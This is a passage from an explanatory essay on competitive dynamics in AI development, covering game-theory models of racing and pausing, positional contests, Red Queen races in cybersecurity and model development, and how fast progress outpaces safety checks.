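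However, the leader cannot tell in advance which kind of rival it faces, since both kinds race until they draw level with it. A willing rival has no reason to slow down earlier, because the leader would then have to wait longer for it and might decide not to wait at all.

A leader also loses more by giving up a larger lead. With these numbers, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead does better by racing forever than by slowing down at once, even if it is certain its rival will pace. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a strong frontrunner could pause because it would probably win the prize anyway. Fudenberg and Koh's race, by contrast, has no finish line, and a leader profits for as long as it stays ahead.

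Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. But firms already far above the line may race on, even under the strategy designed for pacing. Waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth, and they would still face the hazard in the meantime because, in this model, stopping does not remove the danger from existing systems.

The model has only two firms and no newcomers. A third company that refused to pace would eventually set the frontier, and the hazard would rise however carefully the other two behaved. Safety also advances at a fixed speed in the model, so the firms cannot speed it up by moving researchers or money into safety work. Both firms know how large the hazard is, which real developers do not. But the model may also make pacing look harder than it is, because a disaster costs its firms only their profits. Firms that cared about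 harm to everyone else would have more reason to slow down.

### When the news comes late

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. To model this, Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L, so that a model becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only after that delay. During the lag, a firm can race in secret while its rival paces. By the time the rival notices, the cheater has a lead of (1 − g)L, and it keeps that lead because both firms then race at the same speed.

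Below the lower cutoff, pacing was impossible anyway. At or above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag, because a firm would rather pace whatever the other does. In the middle range, provided that the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. If the hazard is constant above the safety line, their formula gives these limits for the example:

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
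|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

The lag is measured in units of the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. When the risk is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, even a short lag prevents it. With any lag, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard, although Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium for this result. They suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as METR, track their internal AI models. Their economic model assumes that a system creates no risk before its release, so it leaves out one reason for this tracking.

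Late news has a different effect when stopping is permanent. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop only once, and assume that the danger comes from developing AI, not from having it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, technology never advances beyond a definite threshold. At that threshold, a firm can stop first because it knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. If news travels very slowly, a firm that stops gets no response in time, and both firms may race until disaster strikes. If news is faster but still imperfect, each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has.

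In another version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, better monitoring can at first destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes fast enough.

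The time available for a response may also shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop advancing AI but keep adding computing power, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier. In an illustrative calibration, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. At the assumed cost of monitoring, an agreement is worthwhile only while catching up would take at least 6.89 months, a condition that holds until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to month 31.8. Mutual racing is an equilibrium throughout, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range.

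### Should one company stop first?

*Racing to Ruin* recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis replied, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. These answers fit both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, because they don't show what either company would do if the other stopped first.

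Scott Alexander's post "Against SURA" started a dispute about this question in the autumn of 2026. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Under SURA as Alexander defines it, companies that take the danger seriously must stop, and their employees must quit, even if they expect the race to continue without them (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). Alexander objects that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

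In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander divides the alternatives into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, which is everything else. Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks that it will probably fail, and that many of the futures that go well therefore depend on Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, spells out Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, safety-minded companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become extremely dangerous, they agree with one another to pause and work on making one system safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up.

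Alexander assumes that some rivals will continue whatever the safety-minded companies do. Decker (2026) makes the same assumption in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, and explains why it matters. Precautions take time and money, so a company is able to use them only if it has a lead. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Anthropic had similarly warned in June that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

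This is a prisoner's dilemma as seen by a player who expects the other to defect, or what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which a laggard exploits a frontrunner's caution. It is not an argument against mutual pauses. In Alexander's own dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the opponent keeps objecting to unilateral pauses while the supporter proposes a mutual one.

Irving replies that Alexander has attacked a weak version of the proposal that one company stop alone. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

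This pause could work as a signal or just give a rival an advantage, depending on what the rival would do if it believed the pause was real. In a stag hunt, the rival would pause too, so it only needs to be convinced. Halting a training run is better evidence than a speech because it requires a sacrifice. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would build, and a more convincing pause would only make it more confident that it can get ahead. The same is true in chicken, where the pause also suggests that the company will give way when pressed.

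Irving's condition that training resumes limits how much a rival can gain from the pause. It also makes the pause the first move of a conditional strategy, which could work even in a prisoner's dilemma if the rival is patient and expects the company to race again if the rival keeps racing. But the rival may keep whatever it gains during the pause. And in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a rival that is willing to pace will still race until it has caught up, so a company that resumed training because nobody had stopped after three months might be giving up on a rival that was about to cooperate.

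Irving and Alexander also disagree about whether it is easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do or to pause on its own. Irving argues that the conditional promise is not necessarily easier to obtain, because it commits a company to acting on ambiguous evidence about other companies' behaviour, which companies rarely do. A company that pauses on its own can define the pause to suit its existing teams. The payoff tables leave out this point about organizations, which could hold in any of the games.

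Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may well fail, and says Alexander's strongest point is that planning for this is important. But Mowshowitz doubts that stopping and raising the alarm must damage Plan C. Extreme versions might, but more moderate ones could help both plans. Mowshowitz also argues that the builders must show a very good reason to keep making something that might kill everyone. Someone who thinks building it is wrong in itself will not change their mind because a rival is building it too.

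Buterin's main objection to Plan C is that anyone can use its reasoning. If the rule is that the good side should accelerate, every company that considers itself the good side will accelerate. Buterin instead wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. This principle identifies a weakness in Plan C, under which both sides would race even if each had merely overrated the safety of its own AI, though it is not a prediction that rivals will reciprocate.

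Replying to Buterin, Alexander compared stopping alone to Ukraine surrendering, or to a country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them.

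Alexander's comparisons assume that it matters a great deal who wins, and that holding the weapon is survivable. Pace treats the weapon as a threat no matter who has it. Pace also changes the decision-maker from one of two armed groups, deciding whether to disarm, to a government deciding how to treat both. The government could reasonably stop both groups, even if neither would be wise to disarm alone.

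Plan C ends with the leading companies pausing while others continue, so it requires a long lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is likely to have less than a month of lead to use in this way. How long a leader can pause before it is caught also depends on who is behind. In Gan's calibration, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, because most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's ideas. The same follower needs only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. A one-month lead might therefore allow only a few weeks of safety work at a company whose closest rivals have ample computing power.

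## When does only rank matter?

In Plan C, a lead is valuable because it gives the leader time for safety work. But companies can also compete for the lead itself, which is called positional competition. If customers and governments want only the best model, only one company at a time can supply it, and a company that improves gains nothing unless it overtakes a competitor.

### Scarce jobs and bigger houses

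The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), partly to explain why economic growth remained appealing even though its results were disappointing. Growth can supply more of most things, but it cannot supply more Old Master paintings or put everyone in charge. Hirsch never gave a compact definition, but *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs one from his book: scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term.

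People get these goods through their rank in something else, usually money or qualifications. If three attractive jobs are open, the three best-qualified applicants get them, and the fourth gets nothing, however well qualified. When more people stay in education to compete for the same jobs, employers screen harder. Hirsch compared this to a lengthening obstacle course, in which people spend more years and money to reach the same jobs.

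Robert Frank, another economist, defines positional goods by comparison with what others have rather than by supply. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) reports that most people would choose a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would choose four weeks of vacation when others get six over two weeks when others get one. Housing is therefore more positional than leisure, which is why the families in Alexander's essay lose out when they all take second jobs to buy better houses.

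Each buyer also harms the others by raising the standard against which people judge their houses. Frank calls this a positional externality. *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (Frank, 2008) gives the example of a job candidate whose expensive tailored suit makes the other candidates less likely to impress the interviewer.

An applicant for one of Hirsch's scarce jobs may not care about outranking anyone, and would be happy if there were enough jobs for all. Frank's homeowners do care how they compare with their neighbours, but not necessarily out of envy. A family that spends less on housing may have to send its children to worse schools. The AI race could be positional in both ways. A government contract that only one company can win is scarce in Hirsch's sense, while a chief executive who wants to be remembered as the first to build superintelligence wants rank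 for its own sake.

Competition is positional when the prize depends on rank, whereas a prisoner's dilemma is defined by the order of the payoffs, so either can occur without the other. Alder and Birch's dilemma over testing has nothing to do with rank, since both firms could have earned 3 and the damage came from accidents. Rivals for a single prize, meanwhile, can waste a great deal of money even if none of them has a dominant strategy.

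### What rivals spend on a fixed prize

Suppose Alder and Birch compete for a contract worth 100. Each decides how much to spend on winning it, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The loser does not get its money back. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.

If the prize is V, Alder spends x and its rivals together spend Y, then Alder expects to end up with

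Vx / (x + Y) − x

An extra dollar raises Alder's expected winnings by VY / (x + Y)², so Alder should keep spending until this falls to one dollar. With n equal rivals who all spend x, Y is (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes

x = V(n − 1) / n²

When V is 100, this gives:

| Rivals | Each spends | All together spend | Each expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
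| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As more rivals join, each spends less, but their total spending equals a larger share of the prize's value. If ten rivals drew lots for a prize of 100, each would expect to keep 10. When they compete instead, each still has a one-in-ten chance of winning but expects to keep only 1 after spending.

Alder has no dominant strategy here. Its best reply is to spend 25 if Birch spends 25, 16 if Birch spends 64, and nothing if Birch spends 100. If the firms can choose only between spending 25 and spending nothing, the contest becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs are then 75, 50, 25 and 0, in the required order. The two mechanisms can therefore occur together, but neither implies the other.

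How much the firms spend depends on the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs. If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 60, the firms are competing for the difference of 40, so each spends 10. Each would also spend 10 if the winner got 1,040 and the loser got 1,000. Spending also depends on how much it improves a firm's chance of winning. If each firm's chance were proportional to the square root of its spending, each would spend half as much.

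This spending is a waste for the competitors, but the formula leaves out its effects on anyone else. Lobbying may produce nothing useful, while better models benefit customers. If a company gets ahead by cutting its safety tests, bystanders may suffer much of the harm.

### Paying for speed with safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early contest model of an AI race, in which teams compete by giving up safety. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, using the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

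The winner gets 1 if its AI works, and each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. When e is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The value of μ sets how much capability matters compared with recklessness. When μ is 2, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as it would by moving up half the range of capability.

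Suppose first that the teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

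If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses its safety level, s, based on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile only when s is greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

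There is also a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability. When μ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But when each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. So extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

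Knowing about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Ignorance is always safest, but public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. For example, with two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if they are private.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can pace only if they see each other's capabilities soon enough. The models differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information to decide how much safety to give up, but not to reward a rival's restraint or respond to its cheating. Armstrong and colleagues do mention that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. Evidence about the technology's danger may also have a different effect from evidence about who is ahead, because it can reveal that both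 sides would rather stop.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model to study prize sharing, includes a formula for each firm's expected payoff. With five teams, an enmity of 1, a μ of 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and expects a payoff of 0.08. If all five chose full safety, each would still have the same chance of winning, but its expected payoff would be 0.20.

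### More firms, or just one rival?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that trade safety for speed, but its firms have limited resources to divide between the two. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. According to the University of Chicago's announcement, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic.

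If more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, yet the firms continue to race. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well "hope to be the one that wins".

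When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe also depends on the critical number. The risk falls if there are fewer firms than that number and rises if there are more. A likely reason is that firms spend some of the extra resources on safety when the prize is worth protecting. Limiting computing power would slow a race between a few firms, but could therefore make it more dangerous.

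The finding that more firms mean more risk depends on the model. In Polborn (2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player determines which levels can be an equilibrium. This result and the exception in Armstrong's model are reasons for caution about merging companies to make AI safer. Going from five developers to three might not help much if the danger comes from having any rival at all.

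Neither Armstrong's model nor the 2026 one separates a firm's wish to win from the fact that it bears only part of the risk it creates. Gan (2026) tries to separate them in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three labs share the risk of catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes earlier. The scenario starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months to reach the end, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power used for research, set in the labs' joint interest, would extend the time to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%.

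Removing the contest while each lab still bears only part of its risk closes more than 90% of the gap in risk. The contest accounts for less of the gap if Gan first makes each lab bear all of its risk. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These percentages do not measure how much real labs care about rank. Gan assumes that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, then makes the contest just strong enough to produce that result. This method attributes to the contest anything that the model's other motives cannot explain. If real labs race because they underestimate the danger, for example, the method would wrongly attribute their racing to a desire to win.

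Gan also finds that if one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down too, though only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise expect competitors to slow down when one firm credibly commits to safety. Both results are more encouraging than Roussel's Subversion case, in which the laggard races because the frontrunner has paused.

### Does the leader take the prize?

All this matters only if coming first is worth much more than coming second. Those who think it is assume that the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that waiting loses its value when the winner gains a large advantage. Since a catastrophe would hurt both sides whoever caused it, the shared risk cancels out of their calculations, leaving the fear of coming second. But as in Papenhausen's model, the risk cancels out only if the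 rival will build the AI anyway.

Leads in today's AI market are short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best publicly available closed models, whose weights are kept private. For each open-weight model, Raschka found when a closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier models had similar lags at release: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

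Other estimates are somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten on benchmarks with private questions. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the usual figures may make followers look closer than they are. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

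A company can stay three months ahead for years if it keeps improving its models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, but by then Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368. The gap between open and closed models does not show how close the leading closed developers are to one another.

Short leads can also be profitable. The newsletter Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, and that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. But once an open model can do a task, the price falls sharply. The leader can therefore charge extra for the newest abilities while followers sell the older ones cheaply. This is closer to the contest in which the loser gets 60 than to one in which the loser gets nothing, although no one knows the actual figure.

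The military and political prize could be different, because the same lag in days can become a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. In Gan's 18-month scenario, AI reaches the halfway point after about 15 months and covers the other half in the last three. A rival three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. The scenario is an illustration, and being twice as far along might still not be enough to dominate a country with its own army and nuclear weapons. But the scenario shows why Raschka's figures cannot rule out a decisive advantage later.

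Rivals will compete for a prize they believe is valuable, whether or not it is. If Alder and Birch think a contract is worth 100, each spends 25, even if it turns out to be worth 20. Evidence that second place is worth a lot could therefore slow a race, provided the racers accept it.

### More applications for the same jobs

People who use AI can also end up competing for rank. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied job applications on Freelancer.com, where employers post small tasks and freelancers send a written proposal and a price. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They compared jobs posted before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

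The average job attracted 29 applications before and 63 afterwards. Employers filled their postings at 97% of the earlier rate, so each application's chance of success fell to 45% of what it had been. When more applications compete for a fixed number of places, the average chance of success falls, however well written the applications are.

Galdin and Silbert also timed applicants from when they opened a job posting to when they applied. The average fell from 1.47 minutes before ChatGPT to 1.08 minutes after. Multiplying by the number of applications per job gives a total of about 43 minutes of applicants' time per job before ChatGPT and 68 minutes after. The calculation is rough, since many applications had no usable times and the later times come from 2024 only. But it fits the contest formula, in which making effort easier doesn't reduce what rivals spend, because they put in more effort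 until each is again spending V(n − 1)/n².

Before ChatGPT, though, the effort of writing proposals was not all wasted, because it helped employers choose. Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score how closely proposals matched the job description. In the earlier period, scoring one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less. Applicants with higher scores had put in more effort and were more likely to complete the job. After ChatGPT's release, employers were willing to pay much less for a better-matched proposal, and the score no longer predicted whether the applicant would finish the work. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-matched ones had taken less effort.

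Other things changed over the same period. For example, the share of applicants who had never won a job on the platform rose from 71% to 84%. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market from the earlier data, then simulated it with no written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. Workers were 4% worse off overall, even though they no longer spent time writing proposals.

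## When does everyone run faster and stay in place?

In a Red Queen race, each side's improvement cancels the other's last one, so the race can go on indefinitely, unlike a freelancer's contest for a job, which ends when the employer hires somebody. The name comes from the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that people in the Queen's country have to run as fast as they can to stay where they are.

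### Why old lineages are no safer than young ones

The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen introduced the idea in "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973), which he published in his own journal. According to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he compiled data on how long 25,000 groups of related organisms had lasted and argued that extinction rates had stayed constant over very long periods.

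Suppose 1,000 related genera each have a 10% chance of dying out in any five-million-year period. About 900 will be left after the first five million years, 810 after the next, and so on. A genus that has lasted 50 million years has the same 10% chance of dying out in the next five million as one that has just appeared.

This is odd, because natural selection should have been improving the older genus all that time. Van Valen's explanation was that species evolve in response to one another (summarized in Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*). If antelopes become faster, only the faster lions eat, and soon the antelopes are in as much danger as before. Van Valen wrote that each species is roughly in "a zero-sum game against other species" (quoted in OxfordStrat's *Leigh Van Valen*).

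The fossil data do not prove this explanation, because old and young lineages would also be equally at risk if they died out only in disasters that no adaptation could prepare them for. In *Reining in the Red Queen*, Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) doubt that such races are common. In their evolutionary game with three species, all three keep adapting in only a very small share of possible outcomes. They add that species can increase the supply of resources by helping one another, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

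Barnett and Hansen (1996), in *The Red Queen in organizational evolution*, applied the idea to companies. A company that faces competition looks for ways to do better. What it learns makes it a stronger competitor, so its rivals have to learn too, which puts the first company under pressure again. Barnett and Hansen predicted that learning from recent competition would help a company survive. They expected lessons from long ago to do harm, because a company can become very good at something that no longer matters. They also expected harm from facing many different generations of rivals. The failure rates of banks in Illinois supported these predictions.

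### A race between two firms

Suppose Alder and Birch share a market worth $100 million a year, and customers divide their spending in proportion to quality. Each firm starts with a quality of 1, and each unit of quality costs $10 million a year to provide. Both firms raise their quality by 20% a year. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Quality of each | Share of each | Cost to each | Profit of each |
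|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 50% | 12.0 | 38.0 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 50% | 17.3 | 32.7 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 50% | 24.9 | 25.1 |

After five years of work, neither firm has gained market share and both earn less. But if Alder had stayed at a quality of 1 while Birch improved, Alder's share would have fallen to 29% and its profit to 18.7, even though its product had not become worse.

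The first year's decision is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms earn 40 if neither improves and 38 if both do, while a firm that improves alone earns 42.5 and leaves the other with 35.5. The dilemma ends as costs rise, because a 20% improvement always brings in about 4.5 in extra revenue but costs 2 in the first year and 5 in the sixth. Both firms therefore stop improving after year five. Each is then spending 24.9, almost the same as the 25 that each of two equal rivals spends on a prize of 100 in a Tullock contest.

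Positional competition can be settled in one round, so the firms could have gone straight to that level of spending on the first day. A Red Queen race continues only if something keeps reopening the contest. For instance, if better methods made each unit of quality a sixth cheaper every year, both firms could keep spending 25 and improve by 20% a year indefinitely. A Red Queen race also doesn't require a prize that depends on rank. The antelope runs to avoid being eaten and gains nothing from outranking the lion.

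Staying in place may frustrate the firms, but it doesn't by itself harm anyone else. In year five, customers get two and a half times the quality for the same total spending. If Alder and Birch agreed to stop improving, their customers could reasonably call the agreement a cartel. Whether the race is bad overall depends on how it affects people outside it.

### Finding flaws and patching them

Computer security resembles Van Valen's picture more closely than most markets do. Attackers look for flaws in software, defenders repair them with updates called patches, and the attackers look for other flaws. A patch can also help attackers. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), cites a Google report that hackers are using AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Anyone who has not installed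 the patch may then be in more danger than before it came out.

AI has greatly increased the number of known software flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that major organizations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. In November, Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026).

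If testing a patch takes ten days and attackers need thirty to exploit the flaw, defenders can test the patch before installing it. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days, defenders must either install an untested patch or leave the flaw open for a week after attackers can exploit it. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told reporters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing, and that this speed is "itself a source of failure".

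Only some flaws need to be patched so quickly. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. A defender who could predict which flaws attackers would use could test most patches properly. But the percentage may be low partly because defenders patch quickly, and attackers can exploit a flaw without anyone noticing.

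In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. Many people suspected AI. The evidence that hurried patching was to blame is strongest for the NSA. In October, an alert had gone out about flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not "come back up" as expected after the resulting patches, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network had gone down during routine maintenance.

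The evidence for the other outages is weaker. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. It did not say what the fix was for, but said AI had not caused the outage. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, experts thought patching was probably a major factor, but the causes were still unclear. A cluster of outages in one month does not show that outages have become more common.

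Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is consistent with a Red Queen race in which attackers and defenders have both improved, but also with attackers having barely begun to use AI, or with most of the damage falling on companies.

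Attackers appear to be using AI more. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 177 reported attacks with confirmed or suspected AI use in 2026 up to November 17, compared with 80 in all of 2025. In 79 of the 177, AI reportedly carried out some of the attack itself, compared with 13 of the 80. But the database counts published reports, so part of the increase may come from greater attention to AI.

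The race could also end, because a flaw that programmers have repaired usually stays repaired, whereas lions and antelopes can both keep getting faster. If AI finds flaws faster than programmers create new ones, defenders could gain a permanent advantage. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, says AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. If both are right, the outcome may depend on how quickly people can install patches safely.

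### Faster progress and falling prices

AI developers also keep improving without pulling far ahead of one another. In Raschka's comparison, open-weight models stayed only months behind closed ones while both improved greatly.

The most detailed evidence about one developer's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI that helps with the research.

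The estimate is uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The central figure of 1.9 comes from an index of benchmark scores and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster.

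None of this shows that Anthropic is in a Red Queen race, because a company without rivals would also speed up if its models could do research. Showing a race would require evidence that one company's progress makes another work faster. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only once unreleased models are included. Rivals can't easily see those models, so they may be responding to guesses about one another.

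In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If each contributed half of the earlier progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better algorithms takes both work from researchers and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, where the two matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic improvement takes nine times as much work from researchers.

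Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, guesses that the real figure is about ten. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so the AI's help has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. This is also running to stay in place, but the cause is the difficulty of the research, which an agreement between rivals wouldn't remove.

People outside the race have gained a great deal from it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

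The price falls by 66% a quarter at first and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the early fall may come from the leader losing the premium it charges for new abilities. A reader, Nils Lehr, commented that some of the fall may come from companies selling at a loss with investors' money. If so, users still gain, but at the companies' expense. Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to the cost of getting useful work done.

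### When checking takes a fixed time

Speed becomes dangerous in itself when developers change a product faster than anyone can check it. Suppose a safety check takes four months, and its result holds for later models until developers have made six months' worth of progress at their current pace. The result still covers the newest model when the check ends. If developers double their pace, they make what used to be eight months' worth of progress during the check, so the result is out of date when it arrives.

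In general, if v is the speed of progress, T is the time a check takes, and m is how much progress its result can cover, the check is useful for the newest model only if

vT ≤ m

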